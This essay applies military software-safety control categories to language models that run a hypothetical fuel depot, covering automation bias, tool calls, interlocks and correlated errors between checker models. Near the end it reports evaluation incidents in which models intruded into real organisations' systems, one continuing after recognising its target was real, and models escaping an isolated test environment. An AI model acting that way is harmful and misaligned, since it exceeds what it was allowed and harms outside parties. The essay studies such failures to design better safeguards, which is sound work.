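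The model could also suggest an order for the next day's trucks, so that fewer of them maneuver in the yard at once. The worst result of a bad order is a slow collision that keeps a driver off work for a few days, and lane markings and a traffic signal guard against that whatever order the trucks follow. The suggestion is category 4 because nobody has to follow it to avoid a mishap. If the model only drafts thank-you letters to customers, its text has no safety content and is category 5.

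| Constructed use | Control category | Index if Catastrophic | Index if Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only alarm for a full tank | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One of several sources for the restart decision | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Suggested order of trucks | 4 | 3, if category 4 can apply | 4 |
| Letters to customers | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For the alarm, the Marginal column might describe a depot handling a liquid that can't burn, where the worst result of a spill is a fall that keeps someone off work for a few days. The letters can't cause a mishap of any severity, and the matrix gives them index 5 in every column.

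The Catastrophic entry for the truck order depends on how the dispute over category 4 is resolved. If a collision in the yard could start a fatal fire, the stricter reading would rule out category 4 and move the suggestion to category 3 or 2. At Marginal severity, categories 3 and 4 both have index 4, so the choice between them has no practical effect.

Unlike a conventional program that fills in a letter template, a chat model that writes the letters will also reply to an operator who types, "Can I fill through a cracked hose seal?" That reply is a different function that could lead to a Catastrophic mishap, and category 5 doesn't cover it. It belongs on the list of unwanted functions that analysts should keep under the Joint Services guide. The depot could change the harness to accept only a customer's name and a delivery date. This would be a stronger control than telling operators not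 to ask safety questions, which works only if everyone complies.

### What separates category 2 from category 3

For a Catastrophic hazard, category 2 gives an index of 1 and category 3 gives an index of 2. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend aiming for category 3, which they call the safest possible category for software that supplies safety-critical information about such a hazard. They warn that it is hard to reach with AI, because the AI is often the only system that reviews the data and decides.

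Table IV calls for several redundant, independent safeguards. Some, like the detector that keeps the pump off, work without anyone's attention, while others, like the handheld meter, depend on the operator. Those that depend on the operator count only if the operator has a separate source of information, time to use it, and the skill to recognize that the model is wrong.

A source is separate only if the model's failure doesn't affect it. If the constructed depot's second detector sent its readings through the same faulty converter as the model's data, the screen and the detector's display would show the same wrong number. A colleague who has read only the model's recommendation isn't a separate source either.

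A source that looks adequate on a drawing may be unsuitable because the operator has too little time to use it. Suppose the truck at the hand valve has a mechanical gauge and the operator needs 10 seconds to close the valve, which leaves eight seconds to notice a full tank. If the operator glances at the gauge every 30 seconds, they will look too late about three times out of four. The gauge is a poor safeguard here, although it would be fine for a decision with no deadline. The restart decision has no deadline, so the operator can spend 10 minutes with the handheld meter.

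A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues gives some idea of how much skill matters. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
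|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings, but even the best group got fewer than half right. Part of the drop may come from readers being misled by a wrong suggestion, and part from their not having a helpful one. For the constructed depot, the result suggests that "an experienced operator will notice" is a weak argument for category 3 unless somebody has tested it.

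### When the warning never comes

Analysts have to consider a missing warning separately from a wrong one. An operator can check a recommendation to restart against the meter, but if the model doesn't mention that a tank is full, nothing prompts the operator to check.

A claim to category 3 should include at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on the model. At the depot, an alarm with its own sensor would work both when the model crashes and when it runs normally but fails to detect that the level reading has frozen. A buzzer that the harness sounds when the model stops responding would catch only the crash.

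Advice can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the model correctly reports the wind and vapor readings and recommends a restart, but leaves out that the hose seal failed its inspection that morning. An operator who checks every sentence will find no mistake. In a similar case, a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed on average two thirds of the AI-drafted replies to patients that contained factual errors or harmful omissions, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

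Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied events missed by people using alerting systems, object to calling this "over-reliance". The word suggests the user was careless, so organizations respond with training and new procedures, which deal with only some of the causes. At the depot, an operator who spends eight hours beside an alarm that always works has little reason to keep looking at the gauge.

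### The experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it against other information. Much of the research on it goes back to flight simulations in the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer that tracked the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

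Eighty students each dealt with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, while they steered with a joystick. Half of them had the aid. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the instruments were always right.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
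| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row is the third row minus the first. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events that the aid failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a correct instrument was on the same screen.

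The aid improved the students' overall performance, which would be a good reason to buy it. That improvement doesn't justify a less demanding control category, because the category concerns what happens when the software fails, and only the row with 12 events is relevant to that.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce the errors, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, nor did training that told students they must verify or having them work in pairs. Training that explained automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it had no effect on missed events.

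The result for pairs matters most for the categories because it suggests that a second operator shouldn't count as a redundant safeguard if both people work from the same advice. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a second person with nothing else to do might perform better.

### Trials with language models

The recent trials come mostly from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in written cases without harming anyone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six cases each, after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations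 contained deliberate errors.

Physicians who received flawed advice on three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received only clean advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the gap there was about 28 points. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

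*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI advice. The review also notes that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to verify.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used a design that distinguishes physicians following an AI assistant's wrong diagnosis from physicians reaching the same diagnosis on their own. Thirteen family physicians held 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with the assistant and some without. The assistant also ran unseen during the unassisted consultations, so the researchers could count how often physicians reached its wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

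When the assistant was wrong, physicians agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Much of the agreement therefore came from physicians making the same error independently, and the 17-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Physicians with the assistant included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

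Doubting a model's advice does not always protect against it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that after a biased response from the model, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, even though the physicians tended to rate the response as neutral or poor. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. The size of the biased responses' effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

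### Where human review worked

People can judge a model's advice better when they have something to check it against. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. The ratings came from three other models, each from a different family. The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

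The traffic light probably helped because it showed physicians which recommendation to doubt, unlike a standing instruction to verify everything. However, the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure. If the constructed depot used a similar light, it would also be safety-significant software and would need its own category. The light would count as an independent source only if the other models didn't make the same mistakes as the first.

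Clinicians don't seem to accept everything a model writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians made little use of AI-drafted replies and nearly always had to edit them before sending. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether physicians notice errors, because neither source reports planted errors, and a physician can rewrite half a message and still leave in a dangerous sentence.

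There is less evidence on plant operators, who are the closest comparison to the depot. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) looks for real-time measures that predict whether a control-room operator will respond correctly to an alarm and notes that little research has used plant records to predict errors.

### What the evidence does to a category claim

Smith's check of a control category uses a nominal rate of one failure in every 1,000 operator actions. That rate may suit an operator responding to a working alarm. When the alarm has failed, the operator has to notice the problem without it, and Skitka's students missed 41% of such events. At a 41% miss rate, about four in ten failures of the model's alarm at the hand valve would end in an overflow, instead of one in 1,000.

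The difference can move a function from one category to another. In the earlier constructed example, a gauge, a separate alarm and an automatic float back up the display. If the float fails once in 10,000 times and the operator independently overlooks the gauge and the alarm once in 1,000 times each, one display failure in 10 billion leads to an overflow, which is in Smith's range for category 3. But a screen that shows a half-empty tank might lead the operator to dismiss both the gauge and the alarm. If that happened 41% of the time, about one display failure in 24,000 would lead to an overflow, which is in the range for category 2.

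The 41% figure is probably too high here, because the subjects were students using a joystick, not depot operators, and a loud alarm is harder to ignore than a gauge on a screen. Even 1% would give one overflow per million display failures and leave the display in category 2. To stay in category 3 by this method, the operator would have to dismiss both warnings no more than once in 10,000 times, and none of these studies comes close to supporting a rate that low. A second automatic device would make category 3 much easier to defend.

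### When operators nearly always follow the model

Suppose the restart advice at the constructed depot was right for a year. At first the operators took a meter reading before every restart. Now they take one before only 1 in 20 restarts and otherwise follow the advice on the screen. The design documents still list the meter as a safeguard and the advice as category 3.

One view is that the category depends on the authority set by the design, and engineers assign it before anyone has operated the system. If it depended on operators' habits, the same software could be category 3 on the day shift and category 2 on the night shift. An operator who skips meter readings still has the meter available and still makes the decision. On this view, supervisors should correct skipped readings with training, and the software's category stays the same.

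Another point in favor of this view is that a high acceptance rate proves very little about whether operators check the model's advice. Suppose the model makes 2,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. Operators who check everything and catch all 10 errors accept 99.5% of the recommendations, while operators who never check accept 100%. The two rates look almost the same in a monthly report, although only the operators who check are a working safeguard.

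The other view is that the category follows actual use. MIL-STD-882E bases the method on "the degree of control that software exercises over the hardware", and software exercises more control than its designers intended when nobody questions its advice. Similarly, a meter provides no fault tolerance if nobody reads it. The standard's clauses on information also support this view, since they cover information that people *use* to make decisions.

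The standard doesn't specify whether a model's control category should change when operators stop checking its advice. Its explicit rule on re-evaluating categories covers older software that joins a larger system. But section 4.3.8 requires the program office to keep looking for hazards throughout the system's life and to consider changes in its users, among other things. A program office that knows operators have stopped checking therefore has to reassess the risk, even if it doesn't change the category.

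The two views conflict only where a safeguard depends on the operator. The sole alarm at the hand valve is category 2 because the operator is supposed to obey it at once, so the operator's obedience doesn't change the category. The truck order stays in category 4 as long as the markings and the signal protect the yard. For the restart advice, the detector that blocks the pump and the second detector's alarm still work when nobody reads the meter. Whether these two safeguards are enough depends on whether a reviewer counts two as "several".

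The category would change most clearly at a depot where all three safeguards were instruments for the operator to read. If nobody read them, the advice would be category 2 in practice but still documented as category 3. The first classification should be based on designed authority, because there is no use to observe yet. But that classification relies on a prediction that operators will check, and once the prediction has failed, the documented category is wrong and the program should correct it.

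A program has a strong reason not to correct the software's control category. For a Catastrophic hazard, the correction would add code analysis to the required work, and the software's contribution to risk would be High until someone did that analysis. A program that had finished all its work would have more to do because its operators had changed their habits.

A model with an obedient operator fits poorly in category 1, which is for autonomous software, because that category has no clause for software that only provides information and the operator could still refuse. Putting it there would change the index only at Critical severity.

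To find out which kind of crew it has, the depot needs to know how often operators catch wrong advice. Asking them isn't reliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in airline-style cockpit simulations falsely remembered seeing warning signs they had expected to see. Pilots who felt personally accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

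A better method is to plant wrong recommendations in drills that use water instead of fuel. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that researchers recommend evaluating the algorithm and its users together, with good, mediocre and poor output. Drills can expose a crew that never checks, but they can't easily prove that a crew is reliable. If operators catch all 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Supporting Smith's figure of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 catches in a row.

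Instead of relying on habit, the depot could also wire the pump so that it won't restart until the handheld meter has sent a low reading taken at the hose. Even if operators then followed the model every time, the meter would still block an unsafe restart.

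## Where a model that issues tool calls falls

Suppose the example depot puts a language model in charge of filling trucks. The model writes tool calls and the harness carries them out. Engineers assign control categories to the functions the model performs, not to the model as a whole, and each tool gives it at least one function. The Joint Services guide assigns an index to each function separately, and the 2010 handbook calls for assessing a function's autonomy and authority in the context of its system. Removing a float switch can therefore change a function's category, while a more capable model in the same role leaves it unchanged.

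Companies are already connecting models to equipment. Anthropic, an AI developer, has opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that lets models operate devices such as microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms.

### Classifying the tools one at a time

The depot starts with one safeguard, a level alarm with its own sensor in the truck's tank. The alarm cuts power to the valve when the fuel reaches a stored threshold, 100 liters above the "full" mark, so the valve closes before the tank overflows. Nothing stops fuel from pouring out of a hose that isn't connected to a truck.

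One of the model's six tools runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. This tool and the one that changes the alarm threshold can both interfere with the level alarm, so the table gives the categories with and without them.

| Constructed tool | Hazardous failure | Severity | Category without the last two tools | Category with all six | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
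| Read the tank level | An old reading keeps the valve open | Catastrophic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Message the operator: which truck is next | Two trucks collide slowly | Marginal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Message the operator: the hose can come off | The operator removes the hose while fuel is flowing | Catastrophic | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Open the valve | Fuel pours from an unattached hose | Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close the valve | The call comes late or never | Catastrophic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
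| Change the alarm threshold | The alarm no longer cuts power in time | Catastrophic | Not present | 1 | 1 |
| Run shell commands | Any of the above, and others that nobody has listed | Catastrophic | Not present | 1 | 1 |

Although the reading tool can't change anything, it belongs in the same software control category as the tool that closes the valve, because the model uses the reading to decide when to close it.

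As with the thank-you letters, the message tool needs two rows because the model can write anything in a message. The first row covers suggestions about the next truck, which are a convenience. The second covers safety-critical information that nothing else confirms, such as "the hose can come off." Limiting the tool to a fixed list of messages about the order of trucks would remove the second row.

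### When one tool disables another's safeguard

Without the last two tools, closing the valve is category 2 because the level alarm can stop the flow if the model doesn't. With the threshold tool, the alarm may not stop the flow in time. If the model misidentifies this truck as a larger one and sets the threshold to 400 liters, more than the tank can hold above the "full" mark, the tank overflows before the alarm cuts the power. The same error could make the model close the valve too late, so a single mistake would defeat both the normal shutoff and the backup.

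The alarm relies on a number that the same software can change, so it is no longer independent, and closing the valve becomes category 1. The index is 1 either way, so it doesn't reflect the added danger.

Adding a tool is a design change, even though it may take a programmer only a few minutes, so analysts have to update the functional hazard analysis. They check which safeguards the new tool can alter, disable or delay, then reclassify every function that relies on them. At the depot, the simplest fix is to remove the threshold tool. If the model needs it, the alarm could reject any value above 100 liters. The model could then make the alarm trip sooner, which would waste time but wouldn't cause an overflow. The alarm has to enforce this limit itself, because a limit in the harness would fail if the harness did.

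### A tool with no complete list of functions

Analysts can list the ways that opening a valve can fail, but they can't do this for a shell tool, because its functions include everything its user account is allowed to do on the computer. At the depot, this might include opening the valve, stopping the program that reads the level sensor, or rewriting the harness. Analysts therefore can't meet the Joint Services guide's requirement to show that the depot has ruled out or blocked every unwanted function.

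In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) describes the same difficulty for general-purpose models as a whole. She recommends building AI risk frameworks on MIL-STD-882E, but argues that nobody can properly evaluate a model's risks without a defined operating envelope, because the model has too many possible applications. She proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, where developers specify the conditions in which the system is supposed to work and look for hazards within and at the edges of that domain.

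For the depot's model, the domain might be fills at two bays, with a hose attached and a known tank size. Writing down that domain doesn't stop a shell command from acting outside it. The depot could classify the shell tool by the worst thing its computer can reach, which makes it category 1 and Catastrophic. Or it could run the shell on a separate computer with no connection to the valve, the alarm or the harness. The shell could then be category 5, provided the separation holds and nobody uses its results for anything safety-significant.

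Some tools have a broad but finite set of uses. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, device drivers under the Model Hardware Standard expose two basic commands, read and write. On a valve controller, "write" might open the valve, change a threshold or start a test mode. Analysts would have to classify each of these uses separately, but they could classify them all because a device has a limited number of settings.

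### Four ways to guard the valve

Suppose the depot removes the threshold and shell tools and replaces the level alarm. It considers four arrangements for the calls that open and close the valve.

| Constructed arrangement | Opening: category | Opening: index | Closing: category | Closing: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The operator presses a button to approve each opening | 2 at best | 1 | 1 | 1 |
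| A float switch and a hose contact can each cut power to the valve | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The approval button, the float switch, the hose contact, a seal in the hose end, and a meter with its own shutoff | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The approval button lets an operator reject a wrong call, but it doesn't help if the model never sends the call to close the valve. Requiring approval for closing would add risk, because the operator would have to respond within the 18 seconds before the tank overflows.

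In the third arrangement, the float switch guards against overfilling and the contact guards against an unattached hose. Each condition has one independent cutoff, which is enough for category 2 unless a reviewer reads the plural "mechanisms" as requiring more than one per condition.

The fourth arrangement has two safeguards for each condition, and the operator completes the command to open, so opening is category 3. Closing stays in category 2 because nobody completes that command. If fuel flowed only while the operator held the button down, as with the spring-loaded handle, closing would also be category 3.

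For a fatal hazard, the first three arrangements all require the same work. Only category 3 removes the code analysis, which Nagy and Sivapragasam think is probably impossible for a trained model. A program that uses a model therefore has a strong reason to claim category 3, and adding an approval button is the easiest way to try to justify that claim.

### Does approval alone earn category 3?

An operator who presses the button completes the model's command, as category 3 requires, and can also notice dangers that no sensor covers, such as a mechanic lying under the truck. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) gives the example of an unmanned system that, without direct human control, could attack a target that is no longer hostile, when a person could have recognized the change.

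But an approval button alone does not meet category 3, and neither does the spring-loaded handle with no other safeguards. Category 3 also requires redundancy, and one operator is at most one safeguard. According to a note below the definition, the category assumes redundant sources of safety-significant information as well. An operator who sees only the model's summary has one source, which is the same software that might be wrong.

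The model belongs in category 2 if the operator has time to look at the hose and can see it without relying on the model. The approval screen must also display the call that the harness will run. If the screen instead displays a description written by the model, it could show "bay 1" while the call opens the valve at bay 2. The screen is also safety-significant software and needs its own classification.

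Without these conditions, the button only delays the command, and opening the valve remains category 1. Even if they are met, the operator has to keep checking calls after hundreds of correct ones, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that operators will.

Nagy and Sivapragasam's advice is consistent with this answer. They want a program to justify any autonomous AI function by documenting whether the design could include a human in the loop, or conventional hardware or software, as a check. They treat human review as a way to make a function less autonomous, but they don't claim it is enough for category 3.

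MIL-STD-882E also advises programs not to rely only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment against Catastrophic or Critical hazards. Relying only on an approval button comes close to this because the button, though a physical device, stops a wrong tool call only if the operator follows the procedure of checking first.

When the severity is Critical, as with the heavy oil, a good approval process can still save work, because moving from category 1 to category 2 removes the code analysis. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that operators reject wrong calls.

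### Giving the decision to a small interlock

Another option is to let the model request a fill and have a small conventional program decide whether it happens. Suppose the depot runs this interlock on a separate processor between the harness and the valve. The interlock opens the valve only if the hose contact is closed, the vapor detector is clear, the truck's tank has room, and the operator has approved. It closes the valve when the tank is full or when two seconds pass without a fresh level reading, so stopping the fill no longer depends on a call from the model.

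The original function is now two functions. The model requests a fill, and the interlock controls the valve.

| Constructed design | Model: category | Model: index | Interlock: category | Interlock: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interlock | 1 | 1 | None | None |
| Interlock alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interlock plus redundant hardware cutoffs | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With only the interlock, the model is in category 2, which still has index 1. The interlock is in category 1 because nothing else would stop the fuel if it failed. Adding redundant hardware cutoffs behind the interlock moves the model to category 3 and index 2, but the interlock still has index 1.

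Category 3 requires a control entity to complete the model's command. The 2007 guide to unmanned systems suggests that a device could be that entity, because it defines a similar term, "authorized entity", as an operator or a "control element" and allows for one machine to control another. The guide supports this reading but doesn't prove it, since it is five years older than the standard and uses a different term. If a reviewer insists on a person, the operator whose approval the interlock requires could be the control entity.

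Category 5 doesn't fit the model, because a wrong request together with a fault in the interlock could start a fire. A developer might argue that the model has no more authority than a driver who presses a "start" button, but that argument assumes the interlock blocks every unsafe request.

Engineers must now do the heavy analysis on the interlock, where it is feasible. The interlock opens the valve only when four conditions are all true. The conditions have 16 combinations, but five tests are enough for MC/DC. In the first test, all four conditions are true and the valve must open. In each of the other four, just one condition is false, a different one each time, and the valve must stay shut. If the interlock's whole program has 300 lines, reviewers can read every one.

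An interlock needs this work even though its purpose is protective, because NASA's *Software Safety Analysis* applies to software that controls a hazard as well as software that causes one. The 2010 handbook's example tasks for the most demanding level also call for requirements that keep every interface validated and controlled. The link from the harness needs particular attention, since the interlock must still work when it receives a malformed call or a thousand calls in a second.

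Developers could put the interlock inside the harness to save money. A harness crash could then disable the interlock too, and if anyone later restored the shell tool, the model could change the interlock's code. NASA advises isolating safety-critical parts of a design and their data from the rest. Running the interlock on a separate processor is a clear way to do this.

The interlock also has to read the contact directly to determine whether the hose is attached. If it relied on a field in the tool call that the model fills in, it would open the valve whenever the model wrongly marked the hose as attached.

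Even an interlock that works perfectly checks only the conditions it was designed to check. The depot's interlock would allow a fill with a broken static cable because the state of the cable isn't one of its four conditions. An attentive operator might notice the break, which is a reason to keep the operator's approval even though approval alone isn't sufficient.

In Nagy and Sivapragasam's study of fictional delivery robots, conventional software steers each robot until a separate switching function detects that the robot is near the recipient, and then a neural network takes over. A fault in the switch could give the network control too early, so analysts should classify the switch as carefully as the network.

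### A second model as the checker

The depot could have a second language model review each call instead of using an interlock. The second model could read delivery notes and consider situations that nobody wrote a rule for. It would count as an independent safeguard only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's.

Engineers had a similar idea decades ago called N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. A fault in one version shouldn't matter if the others work. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the technique again.

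The method depends on versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (January 1986), using 27 versions prepared at two universities. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle. The versions were very reliable individually, but they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level for the problem they studied.

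Supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that some critics had misdescribed the work. An experiment with one programming problem can't establish how often other programs fail together, but it can show that separate teams don't guarantee independent failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared failures.

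Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that, at very high levels of reliability, experiments can't justify the assumption that software versions fail independently. If two versions are supposed to fail together only once in a billion runs, nobody can run enough tests to check.

Language models have even more in common than those 27 programs, since developers train them on overlapping text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the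 time, compared with 13% at random.

Choosing a checker model from another company helps only a little. In the study, after accounting for other factors, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also had errors that were more alike, so a depot that upgraded both models might make them less independent.

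Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The depot's checker would likewise approve an unsafe call whenever it shared the first model's mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

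Suppose each of the two models at the depot misjudges one call in 100, so its error rate *p* is 0.01. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the probability that both misjudge the same call is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Correlation | Share of the first model's errors that the checker misses | Wrong calls that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 11% | About 1 in 920 |
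| 0.3 | 31% | About 1 in 330 |
| 0.77 | 77% | About 1 in 130 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, at the low end for human forecasters, lets through about 11 times as many wrong calls as independence would. The 0.77 figure is probably too high for valve calls, because some events surprise every forecaster and make their errors similar even if they reason differently, whereas a checker could find out the condition of a hose.

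Pairs of models also differ widely in how often they give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for four pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Among cases where at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% for one pair to 46.5% for another. A low share can also occur when one model is wrong much more often than the other, so it doesn't prove independence. The depot should therefore measure its own pair, using unsafe calls from its own work.

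A second model can still be worth having because it catches some errors at every correlation in the table. It shouldn't count as one of the redundant, independent mechanisms for category 3 unless there is strong evidence of independence. Likewise, without an assurance rationale, the handbook's rule for fault trees has analysts assume that both the model and its checker fail, so the checker doesn't reduce the calculated probability of a fire.

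### When the barrier isn't there

All of these classifications assume the safeguards exist and work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes what happened when one did not. The company had been testing how well its models could break into computers in fictional exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, the machines were connected without either company knowing.

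Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two organizations Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed the intrusions.

The categories in MIL-STD-882E, which did not govern these tests, explain why the missing barrier mattered. The models had open-ended tools, and Anthropic had deliberately left out the monitoring and filters it uses with its public models because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Isolation from the internet was the main safeguard against harm to outsiders, since it would have limited a successful attack to fictional targets. Because that isolation was missing and nobody was watching the runs in real time, the arrangement was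 close to category 1.

The sentence about internet access couldn't block a connection, so it was not a barrier. It probably made things worse, because the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

The models' own restraint was not a dependable safeguard either. One model recognized that its target was real and continued in all four of its runs. Another considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The third broke in, then stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. Even consistent restraint wouldn't count as an independent safeguard for classification, because it comes from the same software that issues the calls.

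Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend, though it acknowledges that the line isn't sharp. The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not fully why one continued after recognizing that they were real. The company has an interest in blaming the setup. Its planned outside review by METR, an independent evaluation organization, could test that account.

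A barrier can also be present and still fail. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Verifying that a barrier is present would not have revealed that flaw, so a system with severe hazards also needs a second barrier of a different kind.

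Anthropic says that validating every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. MIL-STD-882E requires programs to verify that each safeguard is in place and to validate that it works. At the depot, testers could fill the system with water, take the hose off the truck and send a call to open the valve. If water comes out, the hose contact isn't keeping the valve closed, even if the drawings show that it should.

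## Whether the required rigor can be met for a trained model

If a trained model in the hypothetical depot can open the fuel valve and nothing independent of the model can stop it, the opening function has index 1. The development program must then analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Engineers developed these tasks for code written by programmers, not for a model's weights, which are numerical values set during training.

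Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that a program probably couldn't complete the full set of tasks for such a function. The shortfall is much larger for some tasks than for others.

| Task | What it would examine | Workable counterpart | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | What the model must and must never do | Safety requirements and operating limits | A complete description of correct behavior |
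| Architecture analysis | The model, harness, sensors and interlocks | Ordinary analysis of everything around the model | Linking a function to one part of the model |
| Design analysis | How developers trained the model | Review of the training data and method | Working out the behavior from the training |
| Code analysis | The program that runs the model, and the weights | Ordinary review of the program | Reading the weights as a reviewer reads code |
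| In-depth testing | What the model does with chosen inputs | Behavioral tests and fault injection | A measure of how much behavior the tests covered |

### Requirements, architecture and design

A team can write down what a model must never do. Khlaaf distinguishes requirements that state a system's purpose from safety requirements, which prevent harm. For example, an automated car has to get into the right lane before a turn, but it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake sharply. At the constructed depot, "request an opening when the operator asks for a fill" states the purpose, and "never request an opening while the hose is off the truck" is a safety requirement. A model that always does what the operator asks could still break the safety requirement, because operators sometimes ask for a fill too early.

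Operating limits make the list of requirements more manageable. Khlaaf suggests reviewing the application, the people involved, the data and interfaces, and the assets at stake for hazards that arise where these interact. The list will still be incomplete. If the depot wants a language model to handle delivery notes and messages that nobody could list in advance, the correct response to each can't be listed in advance either. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a French and Canadian research program with aerospace, rail and car companies, lists this problem among seven main challenges for certification.

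Architecture analysis works normally for the harness, sensors and interlocks, but it stops being useful inside the model. According to Khlaaf, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A diagram of a neural network shows how layers of numbers feed into one another, but no single layer is the module that closes the valve.

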